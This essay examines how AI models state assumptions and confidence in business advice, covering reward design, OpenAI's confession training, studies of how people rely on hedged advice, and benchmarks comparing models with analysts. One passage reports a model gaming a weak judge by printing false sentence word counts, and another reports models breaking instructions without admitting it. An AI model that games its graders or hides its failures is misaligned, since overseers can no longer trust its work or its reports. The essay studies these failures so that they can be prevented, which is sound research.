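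Bani-Harouni and colleagues use a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the model states a confidence of *q*, the reward is ln *q* when the answer is right and ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is −1.23 if the model states 95% and −0.67 if it states 60%.

Adding this score to a right-or-wrong reward could favor deliberately wrong answers. The honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer earns at 0% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this by having the model write its answer first, then treating that answer as fixed and training only the confidence that follows.

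Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Its calibration error fell from 34.6 to 2.3 points, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The chance that a right answer was rated higher than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. On medical exam questions, which weren't in the training, calibration error fell from 44.8 to 11.5 points. Calibration didn't improve on common-sense questions, where the error was 28.2 points before training and 29.3 after, though the ratings did separate right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

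Both studies used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all of their questions had short answers that a program could check. A firm needs months to find out whether a price rise worked, and it never learns what would have happened at the old price. To train a model on business advice this way, a developer would need simulated firms or a large record of past decisions.

### Teaching a model to notice what is missing

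A model can also learn from examples of good replies, without any reward. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families this way in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. Each model estimated the probability of an event, then chose whether to act. One such event was a struggling student dropping out. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to help a student who then dropped out would cost 1,000.

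The right choice follows from the model's own probability:

act if probability ≥ cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

For the student, the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The same formula gives the subscription firm's 48%.

When the models answered without showing their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning costs in the prompt also shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 points more than random variation would explain, even though the evidence about the event hadn't changed. A model might likewise raise or lower its estimate of how likely subscribers are to stay just because someone tells it how much money is at stake. Training on worked examples brought the share of contradictory decisions below 2% for three of the models on familiar kinds of problem, but they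 did worse when the costs came in a form they hadn't seen in training.

In half of the cases, the researchers then replaced one or both costs with irrelevant sentences of the same length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. The model had to say which costs were missing, if any, and decide only if it had both. Without training or step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11–43% of cases. After training on short answers, the weakest model did so in 85% of cases and the strongest in 99.7%.

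Training the models to spot missing information didn't make them good at deciding. In the complete cases, 12–27% of their decisions still contradicted their own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two specialized versions of each model, one to check whether anything was missing and another to decide the complete cases. For five of the six models, the pair handled 88–99% of all cases correctly.

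This is the most direct evidence that training can teach a model to name a missing fact, but the task was much narrower than business advice. The model chose from four labels, and only two kinds of fact could be missing. A pricing question doesn't come with a list of the facts it might leave out. The model was also supposed to withhold its decision when a fact was missing, whereas the qualified reply to the subscription firm still recommends $55 and says when that advice would be wrong.

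### Rewarding questions

Yamin and colleagues leave it to future work to teach models to obtain the information they find missing. Scoring each reply as right or wrong discourages this, because a reply that asks a question gets no credit. The developer can instead score the outcome of the whole conversation.

In the earlier example, asking about cancellations was worth up to $800 to the subscription firm. A reward equal to the firm's final gain, minus a charge for the manager's time, would encourage the AI to ask that question but not to ask about the payment processor's fee.

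Li, Wu and Meng turned to training because prompts alone didn't produce good questions, but training doesn't guarantee good questions either. In the comparison described earlier, a model trained to ask questions did worse than an assistant that weighed the value of each question. Developers usually need a simulated user to answer thousands of questions during training. If that user always replies immediately and has every figure available, the model will learn to ask more questions than a busy manager would tolerate.

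### Confessions

OpenAI has tested a way to reward disclosure separately from the answer, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model answers as usual, then writes a report called a *confession*. The report lists what the answer was supposed to do, whether it did so, and any uncertainties, ambiguities or "tough judgement calls". A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, including how well it covers the uncertainties. The report does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

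OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In an average of 4.4% of cases, the model broke its instructions and didn't admit it.

One experiment shows why the separate reward may work. The model had to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that counted badly judged the letter. The model learned to fool the judge by printing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest that honesty was the easier way to earn the reward. A judge that can't count the words in a whole letter can still check one sentence that the model says is too short.

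"I assumed that 8% of subscribers would leave" would fit well in the list of judgement calls. However, OpenAI's published results cover broken instructions and other bad behaviour, but don't show how often the list includes the assumption that matters most. Most of the missed failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. A model could easily leave out a default it never noticed for the same reason. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly about what developers ask, but not about problems they didn't think to ask about.

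The subscription firm would see the confession only if the developer chose to show it. The main answer could still sound as certain as before, because its reward hasn't changed.

### Accurate confidence without the assumption

A reward for accurate confidence doesn't solve this problem either. Two replies might both recommend $55 and give a 75% chance that profit will rise, while only one mentions the 8% assumption and the 14% limit. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, each reply scores 0.94 if profit rises and −0.56 if it falls, so training with that reward doesn't favor the more useful reply.

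The model could even become perfectly calibrated without learning anything about the firm it is advising. If 75% of similar firms lose fewer than 14% of their subscribers, it can assume an 8% loss every time, give every firm 75% confidence, and that confidence will be correct on average. Training on questions with missing paragraphs has the same weakness, because it taught the model to lower its confidence when information was missing but did not reward it for identifying what was missing.

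Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their framework. Their definition of an error leaves out mistakes that no grader can see from the question and answer alone. For example, if someone asks about phones and means landlines, a model that answers about mobile phones has made a mistake of this kind.

Adding points for every assumption the model states, the simplest fix, would fail quickly because the model could end every answer with the same paragraph: "This assumes stable demand, no change in competition, accurate data and normal economic conditions." A long enough list would usually include the missing fact. The British actuarial standard forbids this kind of clutter, and a reward would have to discourage it too.

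A better reward might depend on what readers can do with the reply. Suppose the developer builds training cases from complete simulated firms and hides from the model how many subscribers would leave. Simulated managers who know this number then read the reply and follow its advice unless it gives them a reason not to.

| Loss the manager expects | Profit at $55 | Decision after the flat reply | Decision after the reply with the 14% limit |
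|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $32,900 | Raise | Raise |
| 12% | $30,800 | Raise | Raise |
| 16% | $29,400 | Raise | Hold |
| 20% | $28,000 | Raise | Hold |

After the flat reply, two of the four managers decide correctly and the average profit is $30,275. After the reply with the limit, all four do and the average is $30,925. Boilerplate about "normal economic conditions" would leave the managers where the flat reply did, because none of them could compare it with a cancellation figure. The full reward could then be:

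reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)² + *a* × share of managers who decide correctly − *b* × length of the reply

The developer would choose *a* and *b*. This is only a sketch, and a model could probably find ways to exploit it. If the hidden fact were always the cancellation rate, the model could learn to state a cancellation limit in every answer, even when customers can't cancel. Training would therefore need cases with many kinds of missing facts, as well as cases with nothing missing, where a caveat only adds length. Yamin and colleagues left half of their cases complete, and doing the same would help here.

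Another problem is that a very capable simulated manager might work out the 14% limit on its own, and the flat reply would then earn full marks. The developer would have to use simulated managers that know their own business but don't redo the adviser's arithmetic, and check now and then that real managers react the same way.

### What developers say they want

Developers also publish rules for how their models should handle uncertainty. In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wants its models to be honest about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, according to the constitution the company published in January 2026.

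Rules about uncertainty may miss an unstated assumption. If a model doesn't treat its 8% figure as uncertain, it can describe its uncertainty truthfully without mentioning the figure. The earlier Model Spec addressed this more directly, with a separate guideline on stating assumptions.

Two other parts of the new version could lead to the same behaviour. A subsection on considering context carefully explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A model with a record of the firm's last price rise from an earlier conversation might not need to guess. The value OpenAI calls care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. An actuary's norms include identifying the assumptions behind a figure, so a model that applied them to pricing advice would disclose the 8% assumption.

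Such general values help a model little unless it also learns how to apply them when they conflict. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec because their answers are too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. In a harder example, a manager would ask "Should we charge $55? Yes or no," and the model would have to decide whether the 14% limit matters enough to mention despite the request for a one-word answer.

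## How readers respond to confident and qualified advice

The flat reply harms the subscription firm only if a manager acts on it. A sceptical manager might ask where the $32,200 came from, while a trusting one might change the price list immediately. Experiments suggest that people readily follow AI advice, even when it is bad. Hedges can make people more careful, but can also discourage them from following good advice.

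### Managers and Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, had about 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Everyone saw a recent price chart and made a private forecast. Some then discussed the stock in small groups, while the rest consulted ChatGPT and spoke to no one. Finally, everyone gave a revised forecast.

In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that managers who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence, and the discussion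 groups became less likely to. This is a loose measure because a manager could copy a figure like $152.40 from ChatGPT without being more confident in it.

The accuracy result depends on a single share price. Suppose everyone initially forecast $150, then moved by their group's average, to $155.11 for the ChatGPT users and $147.80 for the discussion groups. The ChatGPT users' forecasts would become more accurate if the price ended above about $152.56, and the discussion groups' forecasts would if it ended below $148.90. A strong month for Nvidia could have reversed the result, even if every conversation had been the same. Using more stocks and more months would solve this, but recruiting more managers wouldn't. The change in optimism is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the later price.

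One explanation the researchers offer is that ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers impressed the managers. That is plausible, but they didn't vary its tone separately, so a hedged version of the same optimistic forecast might have influenced the managers just as much. The content of the advice could also explain the result, since Chen and colleagues found GPT-4o's stock forecasts too optimistic and too reliant on recent returns. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by one of that study's authors, adds that models show such biases even though they have learned the research on them.

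### Advice that was wrong by design

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text, and chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of the questions wrong.

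In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for those who could consult the model. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

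| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, when participants were not paid for accuracy, confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it. When they were paid, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7.

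Payment made people consult the AI less often, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and they got more answers right. But payment had little effect on how often AI users declined to answer. At the Study 2 rates, someone without AI would lose about $1.30 on 100 paid questions (33 right and 46 wrong), and someone with AI would lose about $6.40 (17 right and 81 wrong).

These results don't show that AI generally makes people less accurate, because the researchers made sure the advice was bad. If the model had usually been right, following it would have raised people's scores. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. People who expect an AI tool to be right most of the time are also sensible to use its answer instead of declining.

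The experiments do show that people often failed to notice when that expectation was wrong. In the unpaid groups, AI users answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have answered correctly without AI. A manager who might otherwise have admitted not knowing the cancellation rate and checked the billing records could make the same mistake, because a model always supplies a figure to use instead.

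### What readers think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's answers convey its internal confidence to readers. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right.

The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

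Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" had about nine. Across the three models, readers scored 54% at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations and 57% with bare statements. The qualified reply to the subscription firm is several times as long as the flat one, so some readers may trust it more just because of its length.

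The researchers also tested wording that matched the models' internal confidence. They had shown people versions that began with phrases like "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how sure the model was, and then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match. Readers of these versions estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

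However, the readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader has a better one or knows how to find one.

### How phrases and languages change reliance

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

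In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested how people rely on language models in four languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in their other language. Participants saw each question with only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

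In a separate test, the researchers had models answer exam questions and include a phrase showing how sure they were. For GPT-4o, they multiplied the share of its most confident answers that were wrong by the share of confident openings that people relied on:

| Language | People relied on a confident opening | Confident answer was wrong | Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
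| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is a rough estimate because it combines results from different questions and assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether those answers are right or wrong. The researchers also tested models in Mandarin, where 18% of GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong, but the models produced too few hedges there to test reliance.

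Bilingual speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. The hedges in GPT-4o's Japanese answers, which made up 59% of its phrases, may therefore protect readers less than they seem to. A firm that translates a model's advice can't assume that "I think" will have the same effect in both languages.

Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain statements, which don't claim certainty, even more than on emphatic ones.

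### Whether hedges make readers more accurate

An early experiment found that hedges can help. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in 2023, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

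People who saw AI answers without hedges answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. Those who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% correctly, and those who saw general hedges 67.9%, although the gain from general hedges was not statistically significant. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, partly because the AI was right only half the time.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 2.91 among people who saw these hedges, compared with 3.25 among those who saw no hedges and 3.36 among those who saw general ones. Readers may therefore dislike a system that sounds unsure of itself more than being told that the evidence is unclear. If so, "I have no data on your customers" may put off fewer managers than "I'm not sure", although the experiment tested only short phrases.

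### Measuring the benefit and the cost

Hedging can stop people from following advice when it is wrong, which is useful, but also when it is right, which is harmful. The overall agreement rate combines the two effects. To measure them separately, researchers have to know which advice is right, add hedges at random to both right and wrong advice, and report the results for each. They also need a group that gets no advice, to show what people would have done on their own.

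Kim and colleagues did this in an exploratory analysis. The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly:

| What people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
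| General group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If *a* is the chance that the advice is right, then:

average change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × 8.4 − *a* × 3.0

This is zero when *a* is 8.4/11.4, or about 74%. On these figures, a first-person hedge helps when the advice is less likely than that to be right and does harm when it is more likely. For the general hedges, which gained 15.2 points and lost 11.7, the threshold is about 57%. Both thresholds are rough because the underlying estimates have wide margins of error.

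They also treat both mistakes as equally costly. Weighting the mistakes by the $2,000 loss and $2,200 gain from the earlier two-outcome example lowers the first-person limit slightly, to 72%.

Suppose a model gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right. Hedging them all would prevent about 1.7 mistakes (20 × 8.4%) and cause about 2.4 (80 × 3.0%). Hedging only the 30 most doubtful, of which 15 are right, would prevent about 1.3 mistakes and cause about 0.5. The gain is small, but it shows why a model's hedges should match its internal confidence.

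### What makes readers check

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

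None of the scores made people significantly more accurate. People who saw no scores were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.7% to 64.8% for the other groups. Word-by-word scores increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%.

Showing people a score for each step reduced how often they checked the answer. The researchers estimate that these people opened a link for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no scores. The display with scores showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The researchers suggest that this was clear enough for people to judge the answer from the display alone. But the scores came from the model itself, and models are often overconfident, so people may have relied on the model's own assessment instead of checking elsewhere.

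Clarifying questions can have a similar effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a fault on a topic they had answered a question about. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock themselves, then follow that preference but miss the requirement to install it within a week. The recommendations reflected people's answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect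 of being asked from the effect of getting more personal recommendations.

The same could happen at the subscription firm. The manager answers a model's question by saying that 12% of subscribers left after the last price rise. The new advice uses that figure, so it looks tailored to the firm, and the manager may not notice that it still relies on an assumed saving of $20 for each subscriber who leaves. The earlier estimate that the question was worth up to $800 didn't account for this risk.

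In everyday use, people seem to accept most of what models write. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed real conversations from 2023 to 2025, including 368,644 cases of someone replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases. Both responses were more common after answers that expressed uncertainty, with a slight tilt towards asking for support. The hedges may not have caused this, because models may hedge more on questions that people would check anyway. The records don't show whether users checked a claim on another website.

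Advice is often hard to check from the reply alone. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address.

### Showing readers the assumption

None of these experiments gave readers a material assumption they could check against their own records. The step-by-step scores in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment come closest, but they apply to steps in a medical argument, which are not facts the reader already knows.

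People may find it easier to notice when a recommendation breaks their own requirements than when it gets a fact wrong, though the evidence is slight. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues had 21 people review one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six noticed the broken requirement, which they could find by rereading their own brief, and one noticed the factual error.

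Researchers could run a direct test by putting real people in the place of the simulated managers described earlier. Each participant would receive a record showing that 6%, 12%, 16% or 20% of subscribers would leave, then read one of four replies, all recommending $55:

| Reply | States the 14% limit? | Hedges? |
|---|---|---|
| "Profit will rise." | No | No |
| "Profit will probably rise." | No | Yes |
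| "Profit will rise if you lose fewer than 14% of subscribers." | Yes | No |
| "Profit will probably rise, if you lose fewer than 14% of subscribers." | Yes | Yes |

Raising the price is profitable only at 6% and 12%, so the test would measure both how often managers wrongly raise it at 16% and 20% and how often they wrongly hold it at 6% and 12%. If stating the limit works, more managers should hold the price at the two higher figures, while those at the two lower figures should still raise it. A hedge alone would probably make some managers in both groups hold.

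If everyone followed the first reply, half of the managers would decide correctly. Researchers would need about 170 people per reply to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65%. They should pad the shorter replies with irrelevant text so that all four are the same length, because longer explanations can make readers more confident. Some participants should have to open a separate file to see their cancellation record, because a real manager would have to look it up and the stated limit is useful only to those who do.

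## Comparing a model with analysts on the same business case

Models often leave out material assumptions, and many human advisers probably do too. To find out which group leaves out more, researchers would have to give both the same case and compare their recommendations. No study seems to have done exactly this for business advice, but a few come close.

### Recommendations written from the same material

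The closest comparison is *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), from JPMorganChase. It uses 100 reports on 25 large American companies by analysts at two research firms. Four AI research agents from 2025 wrote about the same companies, using only sources from before the analysts' publication dates. GPT-5 scored every report from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on criteria including "assumption quality", which covers whether assumptions are explicit, justified, specific, consistent with the rest of the report and tested with ranges or scenarios.

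| Author | Assumptions, Firm A format | Overall, Firm A format | Assumptions, Firm B format | Overall, Firm B format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's analysts | 1.91 | 2.84 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| Gemini | 2.00 | 2.31 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Perplexity | 1.90 | 2.12 | 1.28 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| OpenAI | 1.45 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 1.57 |

The analysts wrote better reports overall, but Gemini's agent scored slightly higher on assumptions. Its lead is too small to mean much, and nobody did well, since a 2 is only "fair". The assumptions score covers whether a report states, justifies and tests its assumptions, so a report that states every assumption but defends none could score badly.

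In a small check, human experts agreed with GPT-5's marking in 80% of the comparisons. The check covered only the agents' reports, so GPT-5 could have marked the analysts too harshly or too leniently.

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, used human raters instead. Business experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts marked each answer without knowing who wrote it. For 33 of the questions, they also marked an answer by the expert who wrote the question, and they preferred it to all six models' answers 74% of the time. These expert answers met 94.9% of the checklist items. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, met 61.9% across all 413 questions.

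Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because the people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists. They had to keep revising each question until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist items, which took about 30 attempts on average. The questions also contain all the necessary facts, so the study doesn't show how either side handles missing facts.

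*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covered more kinds of work. Professionals compared models' work with other professionals' work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of its comparisons. They chose the work they preferred and did not grade assumptions separately.

Graders considered 89% of the GDPval tasks well specified. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context. Professionals might have done worse too, but the researchers didn't ask them to redo the tasks from the shorter prompts.

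Smaller studies also leave the question of disclosure open. Khajehpour and Pina (2026), in *Human, AI, or both?*, had 11 groups of management students prepare economic advice for a firm expanding abroad, first by hand and then with GPT-5's Deep Research. The AI's work got a higher average grade than the students' own (85 versus 81), but its grades varied more (50 to 100 versus 70 to 100). In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), three experts ranked policy recommendations by researchers and models without knowing who wrote them. The experts chose their own criteria, so a high rank could reflect clear assumptions or just good prose.

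Some evidence about tone comes from medicine. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts of medical notes with the versions clinicians had edited. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians added hedges more often than they removed them. The AI drafts of these passages may therefore have sounded more certain than the clinicians were.

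### What benchmark scoring rewards

Benchmarks of professional work could reveal unstated assumptions, even without human answers, if graders gave credit for stating assumptions. Two of the best-known benchmarks mostly don't give that credit.

*The AI Productivity Index* (APEX; Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from banking, consulting, law and medicine. An AI judge marks each response pass or fail on a list of criteria, and the score is the share passed. In a published banking example, the prompt specifies how fast payroll will grow, when the owner will sell the business and at what multiple of earnings, so the model has few important assumptions left to make. It gets no credit for stating any, because all ten criteria are figures with narrow tolerances.

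*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter grading. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and the criteria cover only what the task's author considered essential. The grading doesn't penalize an overconfident tone, and it usually gives no credit for warning about a doubtful input.

The exception is the finance and law benchmark that Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, created. Experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,100 tasks and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. One category, "Handling Uncertainty", rewards answers that highlight assumptions, ask clarifying questions or present alternative scenarios. The score for an answer is:

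score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

Answers to the subscription firm's case could be scored on three criteria, invented here for illustration. An answer gets 10 points for a correct profit calculation and 7 for stating the assumed number of subscribers who will leave. It loses 6 for claiming that profit will rise without giving any condition. The flat reply scores (10 − 6)/17, or 0.24, and the qualified reply scores 1. If the calculation were the only criterion, both would score 1.

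PRBench penalises unsupported certainty only where an expert has written a criterion for it. GPT-5 scored highest for handling uncertainty in both finance and law, but the researchers didn't collect human answers to the same questions, so there are no scores from professionals to compare with GPT-5's.

Nobody seems to have given models and business analysts the same underspecified cases and counted the material assumptions each stated, or tracked how their recommendations turned out to see whose confidence was better justified. Research on AI for investigators has a similar gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of that research, found no paper that tested whether AI support makes decisions better calibrated, faster or more accurate.

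### Running the comparison

A direct test could go like this:

1. Choose 40 business cases that each leave out important facts, before seeing how any model handles them.
2. Have two experts separately list each case's material assumptions, and a third settle disagreements. They should vary each assumption within a plausible range and keep it if the advice reverses or the main figure moves by more than, say, 10%.
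3. Give the models and the analysts the same question, data, tools and 400-word limit. Record how long each takes.
4. Put every answer into the same plain format and have at least two raters score it without knowing who wrote it.
5. Repeat some cases with one decisive fact changed.
6. Check the advice against what happened, where possible.

The experts who write the lists shouldn't write any of the answers, or the human side gets the advantage it had in EuroExec. They will also miss some assumptions, so if an answer states a material one that isn't on the list, the experts should add it and rescore every answer to that case.

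The analysts shouldn't rate the answers either. In Khajehpour and Pina's classroom, one group marked the AI's correct treatment of exchange rates as wrong because the group's own chart was faulty.

Removing names may not hide whether a person or a model wrote a text. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Raters should therefore guess whether each text came from a person or a model after scoring it. If there are equal numbers of human and model texts and the guesses are right much more than half the time, the scores may reflect what raters think of AI.

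Specific checklists also make scoring more reliable. In EuroExec, two raters' checklist scores for the same answers correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.29 for their general quality marks.

Testing on past decisions is the quickest way to check outcomes, provided the results were never public. Haque and colleagues generated their agents' reports after the analysts' reports came out, and sometimes after the companies published their earnings. Nearly all the sources the agents cited were dated no later than the cut-off, but an agent could have read a later page without citing it.

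### Four scores

Two of the scores measure disclosure:

disclosure rate = material assumptions stated / material assumptions on the list

caveat relevance = caveats that are material / all caveats in the answer

An assumption should count as stated only if the reader could check it. "I estimated that 8% would leave" meets this standard, but a profit figure of $32,200 on its own doesn't. "Results may vary" is a caveat, but not a material one.

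The third score is linguistic confidence. A separate group of readers rates how sure the main recommendation sounds, from 0 to 100, because raters who have just counted an answer's caveats may hear more doubt in it. Researchers can then compare these ratings with how often the advice proves right, although 40 cases are too few for a precise answer. If an adviser sounds 80% sure every time and is calibrated, 32 of the 40 recommendations should be right on average, but anything from 27 to 37 would be unsurprising, so an adviser who was right 28 times (70%) might be overconfident or just unlucky.

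The fourth score measures whether the advice changes when a decisive fact changes. Researchers should score the two versions of a case as a pair and give credit only if the advice is right in both. An adviser who always recommends a price rise would get half of the single answers right but none of the pairs. Different analysts should answer the two versions, because anyone who saw both would notice which fact had changed. The same model can answer both in separate conversations.

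### An invented result

In an example with invented numbers, the experts find five material assumptions in each of the 40 cases, or 200 in total. Of these, 70 (35%) are stated explicitly in the model's recommendations and 120 (60%) in the analysts', a difference of 25 percentage points.

The five assumptions in a case come from the same text, so the 200 observations on each side are not independent. A writer may state all five or none, depending on whether they include a paragraph on assumptions. In the extreme, the model would state all five in 14 cases and none in the other 26, while the analysts would state all five in 24 and none in 16. The totals would still be 70 and 120, but each side would have only 40 independent observations.

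The formula given earlier for related answers also applies to intermediate correlations. If the assumptions within a case have a correlation of 0.5, five of them count as about 1.7 independent ones.

| Correlation within a case | Independent observations per side | Rough 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 16 to 34 points |
| 0.5 | 67 | 9 to 41 points |
| 1 | 40 | 4 to 46 points |

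Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole cases. They draw 40 cases at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keep all the results for each case together. They then recalculate the difference, repeat the whole process 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences. Vidgen and colleagues resample whole tasks in this way to get the margins of error for their benchmark.

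If ten analysts each handle four cases, one analyst who never mentions assumptions lowers the score on all four, so the resampling should draw analysts as well as cases. A study with two analysts could provide very little evidence about analysts in general, however many cases they wrote up.

Suppose the model's developer adds the same ten caveats to every answer, such as "exchange rates, taxes and wages stay at their current levels". In each case, one of the ten happens to match a material assumption the model had missed.

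| Score | Model | Model with standard paragraph | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
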